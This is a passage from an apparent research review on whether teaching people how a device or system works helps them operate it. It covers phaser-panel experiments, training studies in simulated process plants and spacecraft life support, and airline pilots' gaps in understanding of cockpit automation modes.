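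Kieras compared these predictions with the actions of the 20 people in his third experiment who had received the control information. Each person faced ten situations, and in 94 of the 200 runs, their actions matched a sequence the program could produce. In the rest, people did things such as pressing the same button several times, firing with the booster light off, or trying an accumulator that could not help. Some explained that they knew the device wouldn't work but wanted to make sure.

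The 94 matching runs contained 439 actions. A statistical model that included the program's count explained about 30% of the variation in their timing. Most of this came from the model's other predictors, which were each person's average speed, whether the action was the first or last, and whether the person was reporting that the machine could not work. Judging from the test statistics Kieras reports, removing the program's count would lower the figure by only about 3 percentage points, so the relationship is small, though unlikely to be due to chance.

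The program underestimated how long people take to conclude that the machine cannot work. They took nearly five seconds longer to report this than the other predictors accounted for. Kieras suggested that people rethink the whole problem before giving this answer, which his program did not do.

Kieras then picked out the 41 runs in which the pattern of pauses resembled the program's. In these, the statistical model explained 43% of the variation, and removing the program's count would lower that figure by about 12 percentage points. Choosing runs because they resemble the prediction makes a better fit almost certain, and he acknowledged that this analysis gave the program every advantage. The result is better evidence that some people sometimes reason roughly this way than that most people do.

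Kieras wanted to show that someone could infer the procedures from the diagram in a simple way, and he succeeded. He did not claim to have found the exact strategy people use.

### When people stop reasoning

In most of the runs that did not match the program's pattern of pauses, people went through the steps with pauses of less than about two seconds and apparently little thought. This became more common towards the end of the session. In the last two situations, 29 runs followed a logical sequence, but only one had pauses like the program's. Kieras concluded that people were replacing inference with rules of thumb, such as switching to the other accumulator whenever the first one fails.

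The rule is sensible in those two situations. The secondary accumulator has no light, so an operator who fails to fire from it should try the main one. But the rule is a mistake when the phaser bank is dead and both lights are on. The results of Kieras and Bovair's first experiment show how often people got the three worked examples right a week after training.

| What has failed (main accumulator requested) | Steps taught | Fewest steps | Correct, model group | Correct, rote group |
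|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 7 | 4 | 78% | 74% |
| Main accumulator | 8 | 6 | 44% | 53% |
| Phaser bank | 7 | 7 | 11% | 21% |

Knowing how the device worked did not make people measurably more accurate on any of these faults. With the main accumulator out, 28% of the model group and nobody in the rote group took the shortcut, but more than half of the model group still got the procedure wrong. For the phaser bank, the percentages amount to two people out of 18 and four out of 19, so the gap between the groups could easily be chance. Both groups did badly, which is more important than the gap.

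Kieras and Bovair counted a trial as wrong if it contained any unnecessary step they had not taught. Their table therefore lists a person who tried the secondary accumulator and then correctly reported the error as a failure. Across the three tests, about 80% of the model group and 90% of the rote group tried the secondary accumulator after the main one. The mistake wastes a few seconds on this panel.

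The model group had read an explicit warning that nothing would fire the phasers if the phaser bank had failed. Both groups had also practised the correct procedure, which was the first malfunction procedure they learned. Of the seven that followed, four involved trying both accumulators. Kieras and Bovair suggest that people merged all of these procedures into one general habit of trying the requested accumulator, then the other one, then giving up.

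This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When people in Kieras's later experiment first encountered a failed phaser bank, they had learned no malfunction procedures, and the only fault they had seen was in the booster, where switching accumulators does not help. Only four of the 20 people with the control information followed the logical sequence. Many of the others may have wanted to try everything before giving up, and the instructions had told them that a malfunction might require a different setting.

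Some may also have suspected the main firing button. Trying the secondary accumulator, which has its own button, would be a reasonable test if buttons could fail, but Kieras had told them that buttons could not fail.

Whatever the reason, people kept trying the alternative even after seeing a diagram, reading a written warning and completing three perfect practice runs. If operators need to recognise a dead phaser bank, the designer should probably add a light that shows whether the bank works before anyone fires it. Operators could then see the fault directly, as they can with the booster, instead of inferring it from two lights and the absence of a flash.

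Kieras, Tibbits and Bovair (1984) concluded that even experts work out what to do with an everyday device instead of recalling a complete procedure. In *How Experts and Nonexperts Operate Electronic Equipment from Instructions*, the study of electronics experts mentioned earlier, they looked for stereotyped sequences of actions when people used equipment without reading the detailed instructions, and found only weak signs of them. However, the experimenters had deliberately set every control to a wrong position beforehand. Someone who turns on the same radio every morning doesn't usually have to reset every control, so the experiment probably required more problem-solving than ordinary use does.

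### Tests with other devices and displays

In *Mental Models and Problem Solving in Using a Calculator* (1983), Halasz and Moran taught people to use a calculator that keeps its numbers in a stack, but explained the stack to only some of them. The explanation made little difference on routine problems but helped with unfamiliar ones, which fits the idea that explanations help mainly when people have to infer something.

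Bibby and Payne (1993) found in *Internalization and the Use Specificity of Device Knowledge* that instructions with equivalent content can favour different tasks, so the form of an explanation matters too. The phaser panel illustrates a possible reason. Its logical condition contains much the same information as the block diagram, but most operators would find it easier to trace a broken path on the diagram.

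Kieras went on to study diagrams as displays, which people can consult while they operate a device. *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts* (Staderman, 2003), a Virginia Tech dissertation, built on this work with an on-screen version of the phaser panel. Staderman gave 50 people a list of seven procedures and had them find the one that would work, which he varied at random. Ten people used each of five displays. Each person completed 30 trials, and he analysed the last 25.

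| Display | Wrong procedures tried per trial | Seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Panel only | 2.55 | 25.6 |
| Panel with the diagram below it | 3.28 | 34.2 |
| Panel with arrows marking the steps | 3.64 | 31.9 |
| Diagram with working controls | 2.67 | 30.3 |
| Diagram with working controls and arrows | 2.75 | 26.3 |

People with the diagram chose more wrong procedures than people with the panel alone, though Staderman had expected them to choose fewer. They also took about a third longer. He suggested that this was because the screen was cluttered and the diagram's layout did not match the panel's. The panel's controls ran from left to right in the order of use, while following the diagram meant going back a step. Several people said afterwards that they had paid little attention to the diagram or had not connected it with the panel.

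These are good reasons to be careful about adding a diagram to a screen, but the experiment is a poor test of whether the diagram helps people infer procedures. People didn't have to infer one because they could go down the list until something worked, which Staderman reports was a common strategy. The first procedure was correct in 30% of trials, the second in 20%, and each of the other five in 10%. Someone who understood nothing about the machine but worked down the list without repeating any procedure would try an average of 2.2 wrong ones, and all five groups did worse than that.

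The list of procedures also made inference difficult. As printed in the dissertation, the third and fourth procedures have the same steps as the first and second, so knowing how the machine works could not help anyone choose between them. The fifth and sixth require pressing the firing button for the accumulator that is not selected, and according to Kieras and Bovair's diagram, this cannot fire the phasers. A person who reasoned correctly from the diagram would have ruled out two procedures that the experiment sometimes treated as correct.

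Staderman doubted that the number of wrong procedures measured understanding, and thought the task might have been too easy to reveal differences. In his statistical comparisons, he also treated the 250 trials with each display as independent, although they came from only ten people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. He suggested that a diagram may work better on paper, separate from the panel, because people then have to relate the two mentally. That is possible, but people in Kieras and Bovair's second experiment did well with the diagram directly above the panel.

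## Training experiments in simulated process plants

Unlike the phaser panel, which changes only when someone touches it, a refinery or a power station keeps changing while its operator thinks. Burkolter's doctoral thesis, *Training in process control* (2010), describes what makes such plants hard to run. A change in one variable can alter several others at once, and the plant may take seconds or minutes to respond to a control action. Automatic controllers also do much of the regulating. For example, the operator of a blast furnace chooses a target temperature, and the controllers supply the fuel to reach it some minutes later. Shepherd (1992) points out in *Training Process Control Skills* that operators may have to wait several hours to find out whether an action was right. They therefore have to learn to choose actions from current instrument readings.

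Most of the early experiments found no benefit from knowing how the plant works. One might expect this knowledge to matter more in a plant than it did on the phaser panel, where people who had not seen the diagram soon caught up by trial and error. Operators can't learn a plant that way if each attempt takes hours and a bad one can damage equipment.

### Teaching the theory

Rouse and Morris cite five experiments on process control in which explicit training in theory did not improve performance, and sometimes made it worse. In two studies, people's scores on tests of fundamental understanding did not correlate significantly with how well they controlled the process. Many technical training programmes nevertheless heavily emphasise thermodynamics, heat transfer and fluid mechanics, on the assumption that operators must understand the principles behind a plant.

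In a 1959 study of electronics troubleshooting by Williams and Whitmore, people knew the most theory but were worst at troubleshooting immediately after their training. Three years later, the same people knew less theory but were better at troubleshooting. This suggests that experience taught them more about troubleshooting than the classroom had, although the theory may have helped them learn from that experience. In two experiments on mathematics, students who had learned general principles were better at answering questions about mathematics, but those who had learned methods of calculation were better at solving problems. Written exams may therefore be a misleading measure of how well operators can do their work.

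Rouse and Morris thought that trainers had presented the theory in the wrong form or given too little guidance on how to use it, rather than concluding that it was irrelevant. In experiments on problem solving and word puzzles, people often needed to be told how and when to apply a clue or an analogy before it helped them with a later task. Similarly, a trainee who has learned why liquids boil at a lower temperature under low pressure may not think of this when a gauge shows the pressure dropping.

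Shepherd suggests that trainers might teach too much theory anyway because a theory course is easy to produce, by diluting the physics and chemistry that the plant's designers used, and easy to deliver in a classroom in one block. He still sees some value in such courses, since they teach people the names of the equipment and the reasons for safety measures, and can be motivating if done well.

### Four sets of instructions for PLANT

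Morris and Rouse also ran their own experiment in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (1985). They used PLANT, a computer simulation in which fluid flows through tanks connected by valves. The operator tries to produce as much as possible while dealing with failures, such as faulty valves.

One experiment compared four groups of people, all of whom received minimal instructions. The first group received nothing else, the second also learned guidelines for operating the plant (procedures), the third also learned how the plant's variables affect one another over time (principles), and the fourth learned both. Everyone then had to keep up production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar failures.

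A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but the instructions did not affect production. The two groups given procedures controlled the plant more steadily. Learning the principles had no apparent effect on performance, and the groups did not differ in diagnosing unfamiliar failures, where principles should have been most useful.

This result is harder to explain away than the failure of a thermodynamics course, because Morris and Rouse's principles described the behaviour of the plant that people were running, unlike the invented physics in Kieras's experiment. *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (Morris, 1983), the dissertation that reports the experiment, adds that the fourth group also learned how the principles related to the procedures. That group was still no better at handling unfamiliar failures.

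Participants may have learned some of the relationships by running the plant, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The gap can't have closed completely, because the groups still differed on the written test. The minimal instructions and the display may also have shown everyone the layout of the tanks and valves. If so, the experiment did not vary knowledge of topology, which had helped so much on the phaser panel.

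Morris recommended putting effort into good procedures and being selective about theory. She also advised employers to assess operators on the real or simulated process as well as verbally, and to help them use the knowledge they already have. The groups with procedures controlled the process more steadily, which is a good argument for providing them, but they were no better at dealing with unfamiliar failures than the groups without them.

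### Rules for finding faults

In *Control Panel Diagnosis*, Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan (1977) compared three methods of training people to diagnose plant failures from a panel of instruments. Rouse and Morris list the experiment among those in which theory did not help. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, cite it as evidence that people given procedural instructions do at least as well as people trained on a system's principles. According to them, this is true both of new faults and of faults discussed or practised in training.

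The diagnostic rules that this group went on to develop are rules of thumb rather than fixed sequences of steps. Shepherd describes a training programme, based on work that he and Marshall published with two colleagues in 1981, in which operators learn between five and ten of these rules. Under one rule, operators scan the display to find where the disturbance is likely to be. Under another, they check whether the controllers in that area are working properly. A third, more specific rule is that if the level in a vessel is high, the flow out of it is low and its controls are working, something is blocking the outlet pipe.

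The first rule requires knowing which way material flows through the plant. In an unpressurised plant with no pipes returning material to an earlier stage, symptoms spread downstream from the fault, so the operator should look near the abnormal reading furthest upstream. The second rule requires knowing how a working control loop behaves. The programme teaches this knowledge before it introduces the rules. If the 1977 trainees learned rules of this kind, their success is evidence for the value of knowing the plant's connections and how to use them, not of following steps without understanding.

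Operators can diagnose a fault quickly by matching its symptoms to a pattern they remember, but only if they have met that pattern before. They can also search through the plant's layout for the place where normal behaviour stops. This takes more readings, but it can work on a fault that nobody has seen, because operators only need to know how the plant normally runs. Shepherd warns that trainees who practise only on a set of faults may learn to recognise patterns and then not know what to do when a new fault appears.

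To prevent this, his programme hides every instrument reading until the trainee asks for it. The trainer can then see whether the trainee is following the rules or guessing, and correct the trainee. The technique is useful for teaching but less reliable for studying how operators think. In *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975), Duncan and Shepherd warned that hiding instruments forces people to collect or report information one item at a time. An operator in front of a real panel may take in many readings at a glance.

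Patrick and Haines got a contrasting result for new faults in a 1988 experiment. Some trainees learned a "technical story" about how the components of a simulated chemical plant work, while others learned diagnostic rules of thumb. The groups did equally well on faults they had practised, but those with the technical story did better on new faults from the same categories. Neither group could diagnose new faults from a different category, which are the ones that would worry a supervisor most.

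In *Training and transfer of a structural fault-finding strategy*, Munley and Patrick (1997) tried explicitly teaching people to reason from a plant's structure. Trainees studied descriptions and diagrams of the flow through five chemical plants and learned to identify features such as its direction. They practised working out which symptoms a given failure would produce, and then listing every part whose failure could explain a set of symptoms.

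People who had learned the strategy left out fewer possible faults and named fewer impossible ones than an untrained control group. They did so on familiar plants, on new plants with familiar features, and on plants that combined the features in new ways, a much wider transfer than Patrick and Haines had found. Munley and Patrick then trained and tested people in finding the actual fault. Those who had learned the strategy were no more accurate than the others, but they asked for more useful instrument readings before giving their diagnosis.

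Munley and Patrick suggest that the strategy helps in the initial stage of fault-finding but that people need other knowledge to complete it. This seems right. If a low flow could come from a blocked pipe, a stuck valve or a failed pump, the operator can use the layout to identify all three as possible causes. To choose between them, the operator has to know how a failing pump behaves, or which further reading would rule it out. This problem didn't show up with the phaser panel because its faults were simpler.

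Practice controlling a plant by hand may also teach people which readings to look at. Rouse and Morris describe an experiment by Kessel and Wickens in which people learned to detect failures either while controlling a system manually or while watching an automatic controller. Those who had practiced manually were later better at detecting failures when the system was under automatic control. They could no longer feel the control stick, so they must have learned something else that carried over. Kessel and Wickens concluded that manual practice had made them better at using the available cues. The finding adds to Bainbridge's concern about supervisors who never operate the plant themselves.

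### The cabin-air experiments

Sauer and colleagues tested whether system knowledge helps operators, using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within set limits. The operator monitors the controllers, diagnoses and repairs faults, and takes manual control when necessary. The operator also has to acknowledge alarms, some of them false, and record the level of an oxygen tank every three minutes. This task is much closer to supervision than operating the phaser panel, because the system runs by itself and the operator doesn't know when the next fault will come.

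Twenty-five people from a British university, mostly in engineering and chemistry, trained for about six hours in either a procedure group or a system group. Both groups practised the same faults with a fault-finding guide beside them. The instructor told the procedure group to follow the guide. If they asked how parts of the system affected one another, the instructor replied that following the procedures was the most efficient way to manage it. The system group had to predict the symptoms of each fault and afterwards explain what had happened, and the instructor challenged any wrong explanation.

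The test included three kinds of fault. Operators had practised the first kind, such as a leaking oxygen valve. The second kind was new but similar, such as a blocked oxygen valve. In the third and most difficult kind, a component failed together with the control panel for the variable it affected, and the repair facility was also out of order. If the cooler failed in this way, the operator could no longer adjust the temperature directly but could still lower it by letting more cold nitrogen into the cabin, which nobody had practised.

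Seventeen people, ten from the procedure group and seven from the system group, came back for a second test eight months later without practising in between. The results below are for these 17.

| Measure | System group, first test | System group, 8 months later | Procedure group, first test | Procedure group, 8 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time out of range, practised faults | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
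| Time out of range, new faults of a similar type | 1.5% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Time out of range, control panel failures | 12.4% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| Time to identify a fault | 109 seconds | 113 seconds | 92 seconds | 131 seconds |
| System knowledge (out of 6) | 2.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Sauer and colleagues predicted that the procedure group would do better on practised faults and the system group on unfamiliar ones. The averages from the first test fit this prediction, but the differences are not statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy either. The procedure group's first diagnosis was wrong for 14.2% of faults, and the system group's for 17.2%.

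The system group knew more about the system. Half of the knowledge score measured whether people could handle the three control panel failures, judged from their actions in the test and a demonstration afterwards. On the first occasion, the system group averaged 1.4 out of 3 on this part, and the procedure group averaged 0.2. People who had learned how the variables interact were therefore far more likely to find a workable strategy, such as cooling the cabin with nitrogen, but this barely reduced the time the cabin spent outside its limits.

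Sauer and colleagues attributed this partly to how people used their knowledge. During control panel failures in the first test, the system group made 1.59 manual adjustments per minute, against 0.47 for the procedure group. They took manual control of more parts of the system than they could manage, and sometimes intervened without good reason. Across both tests, the system group also missed 31% of the tank recordings due during these failures, against about 9% for the procedure group. Sauer and colleagues suspected overconfidence, but had not measured confidence. If that is right, training that explains a system should also teach people when to leave the automation alone.

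A gap of eight months tests memory better than the one-week gap in Kieras and Bovair's experiment. The procedure group took about 40 seconds longer to identify faults than before, while the system group hardly slowed down. Neither group became significantly less accurate. The procedure group may have stayed accurate by spending more time with the guide, but the researchers did not record how often people consulted it. The results support the idea that system knowledge protects against forgetting, but only in how quickly people identify faults, and the system group had just seven people.

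Both groups knew more about the system on the second occasion than on the first, even though they had gone eight months without practice. Sauer and colleagues thought that the questions about control panel failures after the first test had probably led people to think about those failures. Rouse and Morris had warned that questioning people about their mental model can alter it.

*Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control* (Hockey, Sauer and Wastell, 2007) reported a clearer advantage for system knowledge. After six hours of training on the same simulation, participants worked for three hours, with noise during the middle hour. The group trained in system knowledge kept the cabin within its limits better, especially with unfamiliar and complex faults. The group trained in procedures did better on the lower-priority tasks, and the noise affected it less.

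The two papers probably describe many of the same people, which would mean they are not independent experiments. The first test in the 2000 paper also lasted three hours with noise in the middle, but Sauer and colleagues analysed only the quiet first hour and left the effects of noise for a separate paper. The 2000 analysis had only a 12% to 52% chance of detecting a real effect, depending on the comparison, so it could easily have missed an advantage that became visible over three hours. Most likely, system training helped operators modestly with unfamiliar faults but made them somewhat worse at everything else they had to do.

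### General rules instead of system knowledge

An operator could also learn how to approach any fault without learning more about the system. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, tested this on the cabin-air simulation with 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, aged 16 to 22. Everyone received about four hours of procedure-based training. Nineteen also spent 25 minutes learning six general rules, three for diagnosis and three for control. One rule was to avoid confusing one fault with another, and a second was to act even in unfamiliar situations. The other 20 spent the 25 minutes hearing how the European space programme selects astronauts.

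The trainees took a 70-minute test a week later. The researchers had put the rules on a card beside each screen, on three posters and on a slide projected onto the wall, so nobody had to remember them.

| Measure | With general rules | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses, practised faults | 29.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses, new faults of a similar type | 44.4% | 58.3% |
| Control failures, new faults of a similar type | 9.5% | 8.0% |
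| Control failures, complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Self-rated fatigue (0 to 100) | 53.6 | 36.7 |

The rules made people more accurate on both practised and new faults. They did not improve understanding of the system, on which the two groups scored similarly (9.6 and 10.4 out of 21). People with the rules were also worse at keeping the cabin within its limits during new and complex faults, and they felt more tired.

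Sauer and colleagues suggested that the rules for diagnosis encouraged people to stop and think, while the rules for control encouraged them to act. A trainee with both sets has to decide which to follow while the oxygen level is falling. Controlling a system also requires predicting what an action will cause, while diagnosing it requires reasoning back from a symptom to its cause, which people generally find harder. In her thesis, which draws on four studies with a simulated process, Burkolter likewise found that training affects control and fault-finding differently.

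The gain in accuracy is large for 25 minutes of teaching, but the participants were beginners, and they still got almost a third of the practised faults wrong with the rules in front of them. Sauer and colleagues expected experienced operators to benefit less, because they already tend to use such rules. Giving the comparison group 25 more minutes of practice might also have narrowed the gap. Even so, the experiment makes the earlier cabin-air results harder to interpret. The system group in that research had spent hours predicting symptoms and checking explanations, and some of its advantage on unfamiliar faults may have come from these habits rather than from its knowledge of nitrogen and cabin temperature.

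### Putting the relations on the screen

If operators fail to recall knowledge when they need it, a designer can put it on the display. Ecological interface design, which builds on Rasmussen's levels of description, aims to do this. Alongside the pumps and valves, the screen shows the relations that should hold between variables when the plant is working properly. For example, the level in a tank should rise when more water flows in than out. An operator who sees both flows and the level together can notice that the level isn't rising and suspect a leak, without remembering the principle or doing the arithmetic.

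In *Inducing Effective Operator Control Through Ecological Interface Design*, Pawlak and Vicente (1996) compared an ecological display with one that showed only the physical side of a simulated process. People given the ecological display's additional information detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. It made no difference in normal operation, so a test limited to normal operation would have missed the benefit.

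The result qualifies the PLANT experiment's finding that principles didn't help. A balance between inflow and outflow is a principle, but this kind of screen shows it with the current readings and the parts it applies to, so people can use it without first deciding that it is relevant. Staderman's diagram of the phaser panel had no such benefit, but his task didn't require diagnosis. A display is most likely to help with diagnosis when it shows the relation that a fault disturbs and people have to find the fault.

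### Reconciling the results

One way to reconcile these experiments is to distinguish knowledge of principles from knowledge of topology, and to suppose that system knowledge helps people with unfamiliar faults only when they have been shown how to use it. The table shows how the training experiments bear on this explanation.

| Experiment | What people learned | Did anyone show them how to use it? | Result on unfamiliar faults |
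|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and Rouse, principles only | How the plant's variables affect one another | No | No better |
| Morris and Rouse, principles and procedures | The same, with procedures | They learned how the two were related | No better |
| Munley and Patrick | How to reason from a plant's structure | Yes | Better at listing possible causes, but no more accurate at finding the fault |
| Sauer and colleagues (2000) | How parts of the cabin system interact | Yes | More workable strategies, but no significant gain in control |
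| Hockey and colleagues | The same | Yes | Better control |
| Sauer and colleagues (2008) | General rules, with no better system knowledge | Yes | More accurate diagnosis, but worse control |

The distinction between principles and topology fits the phaser panel results and can also explain why courses in theory fail. It does not explain the PLANT results, because the principles there concerned the plant itself. It fits the cabin-air results only loosely, because the system group learned both topology and physics. Knowing that cold nitrogen lowers the temperature, for example, involves both.

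Guidance in applying knowledge explains more of the results, but it is neither strictly necessary nor always enough. People who learned only the principles of PLANT received no such guidance and did no better, as this explanation predicts. It also predicts that people who learned both the principles and how they related to the procedures would do better, but they did not. Patrick and Haines's trainees successfully used a technical story on some new faults, apparently without learning an explicit method for applying it.

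A narrower version of the explanation fits the results better. People may need to practise applying their knowledge to faults, with someone correcting them, and not just learn how a principle relates to a procedure. Shepherd argues more generally that it is a mistake to teach theory in a classroom and expect trainees to apply it later on a simulator, because people turn knowledge into skill by using it on practical problems. The system group in the cabin-air research had this kind of practice. Munley and Patrick's results fit too, since their trainees improved at the part of diagnosis they had rehearsed but not at the whole task. However, this version has the same weakness as Kieras's explanation for the failed text-editor studies, because both were proposed after the results were known.

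A fairer test would vary knowledge and practice separately, using four groups. One group would learn how the system works and practise predicting the symptoms of faults, a second would learn the same facts without this practice, and a third would practise a general method of diagnosis without the facts. A fourth would receive only procedures. None of these experiments included all four groups, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the knowledge itself.

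How unfamiliar a fault is also matters. Patrick and Haines's trainees failed on new categories of fault whichever material they had studied, but the system group in the cabin-air experiment showed a workable strategy for about half of the control panel failures, which were a new kind of problem for them. However, the chemical-plant trainees had to find the cause of the fault, while the cabin operators only had to keep the cabin safe. An operator who knows that nitrogen cools the cabin can lower the temperature before finding out why the cooler stopped.

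## What pilots know about cockpit automation and what their manuals leave out

Most participants in the plant simulations were students or trainees with a few hours of practice. Airline pilots may spend thousands of hours with the same automation, so studies of pilots are better evidence of what supervisors learn from experience. These studies rely mainly on surveys, simulator flights and accident reports. Researchers have rarely varied what the pilots learned beforehand, so the studies show gaps in pilots' knowledge more clearly than which manual or course would close them.

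### Modes and mode errors

An airliner's flight management system can fly most of a route by itself. Pilots type the planned route, speeds and altitudes into a keyboard unit, or dial a single new heading, speed or altitude into a panel when they need a quick change. They also select modes, which determine how the system reaches and holds these targets. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active.

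A pilot makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a cockpit in which pilots use the same display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree path loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who intends that angle but is in the rate mode descends about four times too fast.

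Pilots can be slow to notice that the automation is in the wrong mode. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett had 12 airline pilots fly simulated landing approaches using the angle mode. On one approach, an experimenter triggered the rate mode instead. Ten of the pilots did not detect the high rate of descent until the aircraft had strayed significantly from its path.

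The system can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when it has to prevent an unsafe speed. A pilot can therefore cause a mode error with an apparently harmless action, as probably happened before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot put the aircraft into "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle, the aircraft lowers its nose to keep its speed, and the system ignores its programmed altitude limits. One of the three ways to activate this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one. Sarter and Woods think the pilot did not know that the aircraft had come within 200 feet of its target, and so did not expect the selection to change the mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

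To avoid this error, the pilot needed to know what activates open descent, or to notice the new label on the display. Knowing what the mode does would not have prevented it.

### What surprised pilots in service

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking when the flight management system had surprised them and which features they did not understand. The 135 who replied had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours. Their ratings resembled those in an earlier survey by Earl Wiener, in which about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% that there were modes and features they did not understand.

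The vertical navigation mode, which flies the programmed climbs and descents, caused the most confusion. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did.

One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. At the planned descent point, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while they tried to work out why. Once they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

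Better knowledge would not have solved every problem in the survey. Another 54 reports concerned data that the system refused to accept, mostly because the airline was running three versions of the software that needed different formats. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a problem to report may have been more likely to do so, so the counts do not show how common each problem was. Pilots also cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they have not yet discovered in flight.

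Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in 15 simulator sessions. After the early sessions, the pilots had almost no trouble with basics such as entering data in the right format, but they still had difficulty with how the modes interact. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does during a normal takeoff but be unable to apply this knowledge to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. Trainers in process plants had the same difficulty with classroom theory, although here the facts concerned the system that the pilots were learning to operate.

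### A simulated flight that tested rare situations

Sarter and Woods used the problems from the survey and the training sessions to design an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, with an instructor as the second pilot. Fourteen averaged 1,011 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were about to finish their training on the 737-300.

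Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach. The pilots did much worse on questions about less common situations.

| What the pilot had to explain | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 20% |
| Which two main mode labels appear during takeoff | 25% |
| At what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 25% |
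| All three ways to leave the approach mode once it is guiding the aircraft to the runway | 15% |
| What happens if the descent guidance signal fails below 1,500 feet | 15% |

A pilot who aborts a takeoff below 64 knots has to disconnect the automatic throttle, or it will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left this step out. One of the four who included it believed it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it, though he would have stopped the aircraft just as effectively as the three who understood the reason.

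The pilots only described what they would do, and some might have done better in a real abort. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case, which could have worked. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the throttles to move would think of this in time.

Not knowing how to leave the approach mode could be dangerous if air traffic control suddenly ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots did not know any way to leave it. Another seven named a method that works but also at least one that does not, so they might have lost time trying the wrong one first.

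The researchers also made the descent guidance signal fail during the approach. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display. The system indicated the failure only by removing symbols from the display, so the delay reflects the display's design at least as much as the pilots' knowledge.

Experience helped with tasks pilots do often. Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience made no major difference on the questions in the table. Most flights do not include an aborted takeoff, so a pilot can hold a wrong belief about it for years without finding out. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods concluded that pilots overestimate their understanding and that surveys therefore underestimate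 the problem.

They recommended teaching pilots the system's "functional structure" as well as recipes for operating it. This covers both topology and behaviour, meaning how the parts interact and how the system behaves in different situations. For example, the aircraft will not begin a programmed descent if the pilot has left the panel set to the cruise altitude. The advice is sensible, but their experiment did not test it, because no group of pilots received the proposed training. The experiment also cannot show how often these gaps cause trouble in service, because they built the flight around known difficulties.

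### Where pilots look

In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randy Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulated flight. On average, the pilots looked at the mode labels 2.5% of the time. Each glance lasted an average of 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the main flight display. Sarter (2024), *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the results in more detail.

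At three points, the researchers made the display show a mode that did not belong in that phase of flight. Each time, 10 to 12 pilots looked at the label, but only one pilot, on one occasion, realised it was wrong.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers changed the label without changing how the aircraft flew. The pilots were mainly watching speed, altitude and attitude, which would have shown an actual deviation. But these readings do not show what the automation will do later. During the same flight, the pilots had to enter a new cruise altitude, which put the system into a mode that would not start the descent unless they took an extra step. The aircraft would have flown normally until the descent was due, much as it did for the crew in the survey.

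Other experiments in Sarter's review produced broadly similar results. In one, pilots never looked at the labels after about 40% of 418 mode changes. In another, with ten full crews, at least one of the two pilots was looking at the labels for about 12% of the flight, and the pilot who was not flying checked them more often. A normal crew might therefore have caught more than the pilots in the 2007 experiment did, because the second pilot in that experiment was working with the researchers.

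Eye tracking also cannot establish what a pilot understood. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can look at an indication without taking it in, and can be aware of information they have not looked at directly. The 2007 experiment therefore also tested the pilots' mental models after the flight. The researchers blamed both gaps in the pilots' understanding and displays that showed too little about the automation. If they are right, telling pilots to look at the labels more often will not be enough, because pilots have to know which mode to expect.

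### Teaching how, why and when

In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation on Boeing's research into automation confusion, Mumaw (2000) argued that training taught pilots how to operate the automation but neglected why a mode exists and when to use it. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, quoted Kathy Abbott, co-chair of an FAA review of cockpit automation. She said most pilots told the review team that they learned to handle the automation mainly on the job and that becoming competent took about a year.

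Mumaw thought normal flights were a poor place to learn about the automation. Pilots get little feedback about what state the system is in, they have no teacher, and the system is complex enough to seem inconsistent. He wanted pilots to have a "simple but complete" mental model for reasoning about its behaviour.

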